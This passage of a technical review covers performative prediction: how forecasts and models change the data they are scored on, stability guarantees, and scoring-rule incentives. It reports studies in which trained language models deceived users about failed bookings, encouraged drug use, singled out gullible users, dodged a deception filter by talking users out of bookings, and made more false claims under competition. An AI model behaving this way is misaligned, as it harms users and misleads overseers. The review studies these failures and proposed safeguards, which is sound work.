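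The losses of any two permitted models on the same data point differ by at most GD, so an error of 0.01·GD is one per cent of that maximum. For a convex loss, the bound guarantees this accuracy after 22,500 deployments. For a strongly convex loss with γ = G/D, about 340 deployments are enough. If γ is a hundred times smaller, the strongly convex bound requires about 60,000, so the general convex bound is better. For the online Newton step, the bound requires at least about 20,000 deployments with ten parameters, and more with each added parameter.

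### Several developers and long memories

The same proof works for several developers whose models jointly affect everybody's data. If each runs a no-regret algorithm on her own losses, the mixture of their joint choices is stable for all of them, to within the largest of their average regrets. Unlike the theorem of Narang and colleagues, this result puts no limit on the developers' combined feedback. However, the guarantee requires all developers to use their models from the same round, drawn at random. If one company redeploys its model from round 10 while another redeploys its model from round 500, they may produce data that neither has seen before.

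Even if the data in each round depend on the entire history of deployments, the proof shows that no single model would have done much better on the data that arose. This guarantee doesn't extend to a mixture of the models deployed afterwards, because the public's response to θ₅ depended on having seen θ₁ to θ₄ first. The data may also never settle. The result covers the slowly adjusting populations of Brown and colleagues and the drifting outside sources of Lee and Zrnic, but it guarantees less about where they end up.

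### Calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events

For forecasts of yes-or-no events, a developer can get more than stability. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) studied forecasts that may change a person's outcome in any way, but not the person's features, and required them to be multicalibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and multicalibrated if this also holds within each group on a list. More generally, for features x, forecast p and outcome y, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero for every test c(x, p) on a list. If the only test is the constant 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which is the standard the 1954 papers used.

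Perdomo's method updates the forecaster after each person, using an algorithm that keeps the errors small for any sequence of outcomes. For each new person, the final forecaster picks one of its past versions at random. The error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of people. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, his bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 after about 177,000 people and 0.01 after about 4.4 million. If the tests include suitable ones for each rival model, the forecaster is also performatively stable under squared error.

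The tests in this bound must be continuous in the forecast p. In the step example, the event always happens after a forecast of 50% and never after one of 50.1%, so a test that separates the two would show an error every time. A continuous test treats the two forecasts almost alike, so the errors cancel.

Perdomo notes that an outsider looking at a multicalibrated forecaster's data might conclude that she had no influence and was simply very good. He also shows that such a forecaster can have the highest possible performative risk and explain none of the variation in outcomes. The 50% forecast in the S-shaped example with k = 3 does both. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), by Kim and Perdomo, uses related tests to learn how outcomes respond to decisions, so that a developer can look for the decision rule with the lowest performative risk. The method requires a yes-or-no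 outcome that depends on a person's features and on a decision from a finite set.

### Bisection for mixtures

As described earlier, a forecaster can find a single stable forecast by bisection, but the method fails when there are many parameters. In their September 2026 paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo show that a form of bisection finds stable *mixtures* for any number of parameters if the loss is convex.

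The developer deploys a model near the middle of the permitted range, collects a batch of data and computes the average gradient of the loss. Because the loss is convex, any rival that beats the deployed model on the data it produced must lie on the downhill side, so she discards the other side. She then deploys a model near the middle of what remains, and repeats the process until the remaining region is tiny. By then, no rival beats every deployed model by more than a small margin. The minimax theorem then guarantees a single set of weights for the deployed models such that no rival beats the weighted mixture by more than that margin. She can compute these weights from the stored gradients without any further deployments.

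In the step example, the first guess is 0.5 and the outcome is 1, so the developer keeps the upper half of the range. The next guesses are 0.75, 0.625 and so on down to 0.501, and the outcome is 0 each time. After ten deployments, an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.501 leaves a rival an advantage of 0.0005, compared with 0.19 when the developer fits to the average of past outcomes.

In general, the method needs about d·log(1/τ) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, each with a batch of about 1/τ² data points. Farina and Perdomo prove that when τ is below about 1/d, no method can reduce the number of deployments by more than a logarithmic factor in d.

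If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is strongly convex, the developer can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture. Without those conditions, averaging can fail. For example, averaging guesses of 0.5 and 0.501 gives a guess of 0.5005, after which the outcome is always 0.

### What a language-model developer would gain

Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 36 deployments a year, the 22,500 deployments that gradient descent needs would take 625 years. Even at one deployment a day, they would take about 62 years.

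In theory, continuous updating removes this obstacle. The gradient-descent bound requires only one new data point per deployment, so a busy service that updated its model after every interaction could make 22,500 updates in minutes. But people wouldn't have had time to write anything new in response to most of those versions, so the data would mainly reflect models from weeks earlier. The history-dependent theorem would still apply, but its conclusion about the record is weaker. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether a developer could make many updates between deployments and get a similar guarantee.

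She could also try each version on a small group of users, but she would then have to infer the whole public's reaction from the group's. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Performative Learning Theory* and find that, in the worst case, the group fulfils the model's predictions while the wider population defies them. Their bounds on the resulting error assume a continuous response, an assumption that Farina and Perdomo avoid.

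Bisection helps when there are few parameters. For τ = 0.01 and ten parameters, d·log(1/τ) is 46, so ignoring constant factors, the developer would need about 46 deployments, which would take a little over a year at 36 a year. For a billion parameters, d·log(1/τ) is 4.6 billion, far more than the number of deployments gradient descent needs, which does not depend on d. Bisection is therefore better suited to adjusting a few settings on a finished model than to training the model itself.

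Neither method covers training all of a network's weights, because efficient no-regret algorithms are known for convex losses and a network's loss is not convex in its weights. Randomisation does not remove the need for convexity. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which z always equals θ, both lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every model has a loss of 1 on its own data. But for any mixture, either model 0 or model 1 has an average loss of at most ¾ on the mixture's data, so no mixture is stable to within less than ¼, and no algorithm can have vanishing regret.

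A developer who trains only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network has a convex loss, and under the no-regret theorem she does not need the strong penalty that the classical theorem required.

### What a stable record can hide

Farina and Perdomo write that their result helps explain why common learning methods do not cause runaway feedback. But the guarantee does not rule out runaway feedback in the worked example with mean 1 + 1.2θ. Suppose the developer's guess θ can range from −10 to 100, and she starts at 0 and fits each new guess to all past data. After 1,000 rounds, her guess is 16.7 and the data it produces has a mean of 21.0. Both are still rising, and the guess reaches the upper limit of 100 after about 2.7 million rounds.

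Yet the mixture of the first 1,000 guesses is stable within 0.022. Its average loss, apart from unpredictable noise, is about 6.7, and no single guess would have done much better on the same data because the data moved so far. If the developer had deployed the stable model, −5, from the start, this loss would have been zero. But under the definition of stability, −5 is evaluated on the data that the other guesses produced, where its average loss is about 240.

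The same comparison can hide harm to the public. Suppose a forecaster announces 90% for many banks like the one in the earlier example, where forecasts of 5% and 90% would both come true. Her announcements cause about 90% of the banks to fail, so a rival who says 5% looks badly wrong on that record, and the forecast of 90% is stable. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions would ensure that stable models also have the lowest performative risk. Even the lowest performative risk would only mean that the forecaster's errors are small, because performative risk does not count failed banks.

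The guarantee also holds if people believe whatever the system predicts, so that R(p) = p and every forecast comes true. Suppose the forecaster starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and always announces the share of successes so far. In this process, known as a Pólya urn, the forecast settles down, but its final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

### Working from an approximate map

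To evaluate an alternative model on the data it would have produced, a developer needs some description of how people respond. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, assume that the developer has an approximate distribution map and wants protection against its errors. For each model θ, they consider every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of r from the one the map predicts, and take the highest expected loss among them. They then choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss. If the true map lies within this radius, the model's true performative risk cannot exceed its worst-case loss.

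Searching through every possible distribution would be impossible, but Xue and Sun show that the worst case equals the minimum over m > 0 of

m · log E[exp(ℓ(z; θ)/m)] + m · r,

where z comes from the approximate map. The exponential gives extra weight to data on which the model does badly. A developer can alternate between finding the best θ for a fixed m and the best m for a fixed θ.

In the paper's simplest example, the loss is θz and z is normally distributed around a mean that depends on θ. Suppose the approximate map gives a mean of 1 + θ and a standard deviation of 1. The model with the lowest risk under this map is θ = −0.5, with a risk of −0.25. A radius of 0.08 allows the true mean to differ from 1 + θ by up to 0.4, and the robust choice is then θ = −0.3. If the approximate map is exactly right, the robust choice has a risk of −0.21, slightly worse than −0.25. In the worst case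 within the radius, its risk is −0.09, compared with −0.05 for θ = −0.5.

The robust method allows similar models to produce very different data, but its guarantee depends on the radius being large enough. As with the χ² divergence, no radius covers data to which the approximate map assigns zero probability. Xue and Sun suggest that the developer list the maps it wants protection against and choose a radius that covers them. If the public has not yet encountered the model, the developer has to guess how people will respond in order to make that list.

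## When the system learns to use its influence

Repeated retraining treats the data as given, and the public's reaction may or may not prevent the procedure from converging. If a developer instead rewards a system for what happens after its output, the system can score better by making events easier to predict or users easier to please, and training favours any behaviour that has this effect.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of improving with a simple identity. Let φ be the model in use and θ a possible replacement, and let Risk(θ, D) be the expected loss of θ on the distribution D. Then

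PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning lowers the loss on the current data, D(φ). Steering lowers the difference in brackets, which is the change in loss from moving the data.

The S-shaped forecasting example with k = 8 shows how much steering can reduce error. A forecast of 50% is stable there, with an expected squared error of 0.25. On the data this forecast produces, a forecast of 100% would have an error of 0.5, so retraining stays at 50%. But announcing 100% makes the event 98.2% likely. This shift in the data lowers the error of the 100% forecast from 0.5 to 0.018.

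Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm that cannot influence its users to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market as it is. A firm with performative power is like a price maker. Whether a powerful firm's models use that power depends partly on how the firm trains them.

### What each kind of training rewards

| Training procedure | What the developer scores | Can steering improve the score? |
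|---|---|---|
| Fitting to past text or resolved questions | Predictions of data that already exist | No |
| Reinforcement learning on user approval | Ratings that users give after reading the replies | Yes, through anything that changes before the rating |
| Rewarding published forecasts on outcomes that resolve during training | Events that happen after the announcement | Yes |
| Choosing among trained models by their results | Each model's record in conditions it helped to create | Yes, even if no model's own training rewards it |

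Selection is easy to overlook, because a developer may fit every candidate model to past data and still keep the one that people use most. OpenAI's A/B test before the sycophantic GPT-4o release was this kind of selection, although it compared only two versions.

### Why a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty

For a yes-or-no event, the performative risk of a forecast p under squared error is

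PR(p) = (p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

The squared gap measures how wrong the forecast is, and R(p)(1 − R(p)) measures how uncertain the event remains after the announcement. When R is constant, the forecaster can change only the gap, so honesty is best. When R responds to the forecast, she can accept a larger gap to make the event more certain.

With k = 8, the three stable forecasts are equally accurate, but their scores differ. The expected squared error is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.021 at 2.1% and 97.9%, so a forecaster who wants a good score avoids 50%. She does even better by announcing 100%, which has an expected error of 0.018, although the event's true probability is then 98.2%. By symmetry, announcing 0% gives the same expected error. She therefore has an incentive to make the outcome nearly certain, but no reason to prefer one outcome over the other.

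Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. For two outcomes, a little calculus shows why. Let V(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p. A known theorem says that V is convex and that a forecaster who announces p when the true probability is R(p) expects to score

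V(p) + V′(p)(R(p) − p).

If her best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of this expression is zero there, which gives

p − R(p) = R′(p) · V′(p)/V″(p).

An honest forecast makes the left side zero, so it can be the best one only if a small change in the announcement would not affect the event or if V′ is zero. V′ is zero at no more than one probability. For squared error that probability is 50%, where an honest forecaster scores worst. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if a smooth response is drawn at random, then with probability 1 no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores best.

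The same equation limits how dishonest the best forecast can be. If γ is now the strong convexity of V, the gap between forecast and truth is at most

ε × (steepest slope of V)/γ.

When ε is below 1, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the stable one is at most this bound divided by 1 − ε. For squared-error scoring with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast's error is at most ε times its distance from 50%, so it never exceeds ε/2. An ε of 0.1 allows an error of up to 5 percentage points, and an ε of 0.5 allows up to 25.

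These errors can arise even when the conditions of the convergence theorem are easily met. If R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, then ρ is 0.5 and retraining converges to the honest forecast of 40%. But the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0. A forecaster who maximises her score therefore gives the event a probability of zero, and it then happens 20% of the time.

The effect is smaller when the influence is as weak as that of the persuasive assistant in the earlier example, where R(p) = 0.46 + 0.28p. Suppose the developer scores the assistant's estimate of public support against individual people's yes-or-no answers. The best-scoring estimate is 72.7%, which produces actual support of 66.4%, while retraining would settle at 63.9%. Steering improves the score because each person's answer is easier to guess when the public is more one-sided. If the developer instead scored the estimate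 against the measured share of supporters, 63.9% would be exactly right, so no other estimate could score better.

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best-scoring forecasts for straight-line responses with slopes between 0 and 1. The largest error matches the bound up to a slope of 0.5 and then shrinks, because the outcome follows the forecast more closely. At a slope of 0.9, the largest error is only five points, so someone who checks only the forecaster's accuracy can miss most of her influence. For example, if the honest forecast is just above 50%, the best-scoring one is 100%, and announcing it makes the event about 95% likely.

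For questions with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best-scoring forecast within the time limit for 948 of them. These forecasts missed the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, which is equivalent to two of the five probabilities each being wrong by seven percentage points. Stronger influence was only weakly correlated with larger errors (0.31), and the position of the honest forecast mattered more.

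In one hypothetical example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the published forecast changes the chance of a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would be honest, meaning that the chance of a run would match the forecast once it was published. Under squared error, however, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%. The expected error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, which would have been exactly right and after which the bank would probably have survived.

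### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

With two outcomes, a scoring rule can keep the gap small. The gap depends on V′/V″, and if V grows like e^(cp), that ratio is 1/c everywhere. With a slope of at most 0.5 and c = 50, the gap never exceeds one percentage point. But such a rule penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%, so a model trained with it would forecast events near 50% poorly.

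Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a small gap has this defect and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. The smallest achievable error grows at least in proportion to ε when ε is small.

Even if a repair works for two outcomes, the forecaster still prefers some honest forecasts to others. Because V is convex, either the lowest or the highest honest forecast scores best. With k = 8 and the exponential rule, she would choose the honest forecast of roughly 97.9% and bring the event about.

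Asking for a forecast for each possible decision can still give the forecaster a reason to influence which decision is made. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which a decision-maker wants a result that has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens, but only for the action taken. If she is honest, the decision-maker picks A and her expected score is −0.69. If she forecasts honestly for B but claims that A has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker picks B and her expected score is −0.56. Nobody tests her false claim about A because A is not taken. She scores better because the outcome under B is easier to predict, while the decision-maker's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%.

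### Selection can find what gradients miss

These theorems describe what earns the best score, but they do not establish that a training procedure will find it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) began the experimental work on this question. It distinguishes incentives that are present, meaning that the behaviour would improve performance, from incentives that are revealed, meaning that the learner would come to follow them. A training method that ignores later consequences may keep an incentive hidden until somebody changes the method.

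Their simplest test involves no people. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best guess for the current round is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance later. Ordinary gradient descent accounts only for the guess's effect on the current loss, so it learns to guess zero.

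Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, many learners now sacrificed accuracy on the second number, even though the loss function had not changed. The selection step compared learners on losses that their own earlier guesses had helped determine, so it favoured learners whose guesses had lowered their later losses.

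In another test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point on the next move. The algorithm was set to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Standard policy-gradient learners behaved as intended, but populations of learners under selection often cooperated.

Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, failed in three of five runs without any selection, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its data on cooperating came mostly from steps when it had just cooperated and was collecting the benefit. Steady cooperation earned 0 and steady defection earned −½, so cooperating looked no worse than defecting. A developer who removes all reward for the future may therefore still get a system that gives up immediate reward for later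 reward.

The last experiment simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and changed users' interests more. But at equal accuracy, selected recommenders caused more change than ordinary ones above 60% accuracy and less below it. Because the researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, it shows that selection can exploit such reactions, but not how large they are in real life.

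### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from toy learners to language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. They used four kinds of conversation, each one or two turns long, and at first made every user's feedback exploitable.

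Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model came to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rated encouragement highly. When users asked political questions, it agreed with their views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, and they had no way to check. Similar training also made Gemma-2 models harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

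Two of the four set-ups reward steering, in the sense of changing what a person does next. When a booking failed, the model sometimes tried to talk the user out of booking, which avoided the poor rating that users tended to give when it admitted the failure. In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model left out the dangers and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In the drug and political conversations, by contrast, users already held the views that the model learned to endorse. Training changed the replies they received, but the experiment did not measure how those replies affected the users.

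The researchers then made only some users exploitable in the conversations about drugs and violence. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say outright that a user was gullible. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity had barely changed even when all users were exploitable, and for this model they did not change at all.

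Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Using standard safety examples for up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on the tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filter stopped the false claims, but the trained model then began discouraging users from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter penalised open deception but left the incentive to avoid a bad rating in place.

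### Competing for an audience

In a market, a model's reward may depend on beating another model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and, in the version shown in the table, also trained it to predict the audience's stated reasons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims.

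| Model and task | Wins against its untrained self | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases and less common in the sixth. These changes were only loosely related to success. Qwen's sales pitches, for example, won barely more often than before, but more of them misdescribed the product. The paper's headline figures pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from one training method and the rise from the other. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

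These audiences chose between messages and did not return, so nothing a model wrote could change what the same people preferred later. The experiment shows that training on audience choices makes a model better at winning them, but it does not test whether a model learns to steer people's preferences over a longer period.

Real audiences can also choose which model to use, which affects whose feedback each developer receives. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. To test what such sorting could do, they trained two copies of each model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from 90% Republicans. On 160 new survey questions that divide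 the parties, the copies chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the differences followed party lines on average.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs of models on identical audiences for comparison. They also chose the 90/10 split as a stress test. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions. No model in this experiment gained by changing its audience. A model that pleases one party attracts more of that party's users, and their feedback pushes it further toward that party. This loop can occur without rewarding the model for steering its audience. The researchers ran the full loop only in a simulation.

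They also trained single models on feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, but Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. As with the gullible users, a model can learn from feedback to treat people differently, but the extent varies by model.

### How far simulated users stand in for people

Every audience that rewarded a model in these experiments was artificial. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying models and collecting fresh ratings would be expensive, and that encouraging real people to take drugs would be unethical. They argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for flattery but less clear for the smokers, because the researchers wrote the smokers' good experience into the simulation.

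El and Zou checked their simulated audience directly against people in only one of the six cases. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, while the simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. The simulation was therefore almost exactly right on average for a choice between two short texts.

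Changes of belief in conversation are harder to simulate. The language models that Shen and colleagues tested predicted individual shifts only moderately well, and some overestimated the average shift while others underestimated it. *UserLM-R1* (2026), which describes a user simulator, criticises the usual test conversations for assuming a cooperative agent. It adds 220 conversations in which the agent uses tactics such as false urgency to pressure the simulated user into abandoning a goal. Simulations would overstate how well manipulation works if the simulated users gave in too easily, and would miss its effect if they never gave in.

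Training makes such errors worse because it searches for whatever earns a high rating from the simulator being used. Some of the methods it finds may work only on language models, and it may miss others that would work on people but not on the simulator. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit a weakness in the source of the reward. How often and how strongly they would do so with real users is still unknown.

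### Sensitivity as a product of training

Suppose the forecaster in the S-shaped example can choose both the value of her forecast and how forcefully to present it, and that the forcefulness sets k anywhere between 2 and 8. In a pilot where k is 2, the developer measures a steepest slope of 0.5 and concludes, correctly for that k, that retraining would converge to 50%.

Suppose training now rewards the system for its score on the outcomes that follow its forecasts. At a forecast of exactly 50%, extra force (a larger k) doesn't change the loss. If the forecast is even slightly above or below 50%, a larger k lowers the loss, and a more extreme forecast then lowers it further. Training therefore ends at k = 8 with a forecast of 0% or 100%. The loss falls from 0.25 to 0.018, and the slope, which the developer measured as 0.5, rises to 2.

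The sensitivity bound has to cover every permitted model, including those with large effects, so the 0.5 measured in the pilot was never strictly the bound. Training affects which of the permitted models the developer ends up with. Retraining to fit the data has no particular tendency to favour models with large effects, so a measurement on ordinary releases may remain a fair guide for some time. Rewarding results favours those models whenever a large effect increases the reward, and training then moves outside the part of the permitted set that the pilot measured.

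A system can increase its influence by choosing whom to address as well as how. If it learns to move 2% of users by 50 points and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is one point. A pilot with 300 people would include about six of the users it can move. The small average is correct, but it is little help in predicting what happens when the system has more such users or learns to recognise another group.

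People's responses aren't constant either. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an agent that tried to move their beliefs on one of eight topics, and some saw notices during the chat that pointed out its manipulative tactics. The notices reduced the shift towards the agent's goal by 78%, or about 12 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). A developer who measured sensitivity with the notices in place would therefore get a much lower figure than one who measured it without them. Rewarding the agent for shifting beliefs would then favour tactics that the notices missed. The agent was not trained against the notices in the experiment, so it is unknown how much of the reduction would last under such training.

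Experiments with real people have so far found only modest evidence that training raises influence. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, selecting the most persuasive replies and fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues each added at most 2.3 points. In the bookshop experiment of Salvi and colleagues, an instruction to persuade had a far larger effect, which suggests that some models already have the ability and that reward could lead them to use it.

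### When training gives steering no reward

The case against worrying about learned steering is strongest for systems that only predict. If a developer holds the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, the gradient reflects only how well the forecast fits those outcomes, not how the forecast changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated fitting and repeated gradient descent then lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. They prove a similar result for a prediction market in which each trader has little weight, since no trader gains much by moving the outcome.

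With k = 8, a forecaster trained in this way who starts at 51% still ends at 97.9% and makes the event nearly certain. She has a large effect on the world, but training did not select that effect for improving her score. Krueger and colleagues' plain gradient learners fit this account, since they almost never steered even though steering would have benefited them.

Williams and colleagues found that, even when training rewarded steering, longer conversations did not significantly increase harmful behaviour. They tried conversations of up to ten turns instead of one or two, which should give a model more room to change a user's mind before the rating, but training became unstable. They attribute these results to their training method and expect better methods to overcome this limit.

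Hudson lists four ways steering could still arise when no gradient runs through the outcome. A model might run its own search, comparing possible forecasts by their expected scores. Selection among models, or competition between companies, might favour models that steer. A model trained only on historical questions might behave differently once its answers can affect events. And developers might some day build powerful models without gradient training.

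The evidence for these routes is uneven. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated selection, but only in very small systems. The route through historical questions is harder to assess because, during training, a model that outputs its best estimate and a model that outputs whatever will score best give identical answers. Their forecasts differ only when someone publishes them and people react.

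## Designs meant to keep a predictor's influence out of its training

If a developer scores a forecaster on events that its published forecasts affect, the forecaster can raise its score by steering those events. Several designs are meant to keep this influence from affecting the forecaster's reward. The convergence theorem requires people's response to the forecasts to be weak. None of these designs has that requirement, but most require some other assumption about how people respond.

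### Stopping the gradient at the outcome

A stop-gradient is an instruction in machine-learning software to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a gradient. If the developer applies it to the outcome, the part of the performative risk's gradient that rewards steering the outcome is removed, leaving only the part that improves the fit to the data.

In the earlier example with R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the derivative of the expected squared error is the sum of p − 0.4, from the forecast's fit to the event's probability, and 0.5 − p, from the forecast's effect on that probability. The sum is 0.1 at every p, so the best-scoring forecast was zero. The stop-gradient leaves only p − 0.4, and training moves the forecast to 40%, where it equals the event's probability.

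Treutlein and Hudson prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, the forecasts that score best when the event's probability is held fixed are exactly the self-consistent ones. They also show that training with small gradient steps from a nearby start converges to such a forecast if R is smooth there with a slope below 1, and the scoring rule is smooth there and curved strongly enough to correct small errors.

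Any negative slope meets this condition, however steep, so small steps settle at 50% in the S-shaped example with k = −8. A strong response therefore no longer gives the forecaster a reason to be dishonest, but it can still leave several honest forecasts, as it does with k = 8. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that such a forecaster could be safer if the only self-consistent forecast is safe, or if there are several and most are safe.

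To apply the method, the developer scores each forecast on the outcome that occurred and differentiates with that outcome held fixed. Several common techniques bring the forecast's influence back into training. Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning compare forecasts by the scores they received, which include the effect of the announcement. A search over training settings that keeps the settings with the lowest accumulated loss does the same. Averaging over past outcomes is harmless by comparison. Treutlein and Hudson analyse Armstrong's "backwards-facing oracle", which trains on its average loss over all earlier outcomes. They show that if it converges to a forecast strictly between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, that forecast is self-consistent.

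### Questions about a world in which nobody reads the answer

A counterfactual oracle avoids the problem of several honest answers. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a design in which a random device sometimes withholds the oracle's answer from everybody, and the developer scores only the withheld answers. An answer that nobody reads cannot change the event it predicts, so the sensitivity of the scored data to that answer is zero, whatever the shape of R.

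The method requires many questions. If the device withholds one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions yield 100 scored outcomes. Over a long run of questions, published answers may also affect the scored outcomes, because an answer that people read last week may influence an event whose forecast is withheld today. A system that optimized for its later scores could therefore still gain from using its published answers to steer events.

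Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions in general. He is responding to more recent proposals to ask how likely an event would be if the answer were deleted or had no effect. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this premise is false, so when the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in. In the earlier example, an event has a 10% chance if nobody publishes a forecast and a 90% chance if somebody does. The oracle correctly answers 10%, but once people read that answer, the chance is 90%.

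How much it matters that a forecast leaves out its own influence depends on the question. A school deciding which pupils to help needs to know who would fail to graduate without help, and a forecast that already accounted for the help would hide who needs it. But a depositor deciding whether to withdraw her money needs to know how likely the bank is to fail now that everybody has read the forecast.

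### The Scientist AI Predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies a system, the Predictor, that estimates the probability of statements written in ordinary language. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as claims of the form "this source stated X in 2025", so the Predictor has to infer whether X is true instead of learning to repeat it.

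The central requirement is that the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes and choosing between versions by their record after release, which is how the populations of learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments came to steer outcomes. The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and it treats those answers as interventions from outside.

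Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement: training must behave the same way if one relabels the possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of a move up equals the forecast if the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the number without ever being wrong. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down must forecast 50% when the number is at zero, and must match any upward push at 5 with an equal downward push at −5. It therefore can't drive the number to 10 from every starting point, although it could hold it at zero. The requirement applies to the training process because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues leave open exactly how this version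 relates to the informal one.

The surrounding code, called the Scaffold, searches for self-consistent forecasts and chooses among them, so the Predictor does not. A forecast q is self-consistent if the Predictor would still give it after accounting for the effect of announcing q. In the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues, 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. The Scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as calibration on the fixed dataset or the lowest predicted probability of harm, which would be 10% if the harm is a bank run. If no forecast qualifies, the Scaffold can pick the one that comes closest. In the step example, that is 50%, and announcing it makes the event certain to happen.

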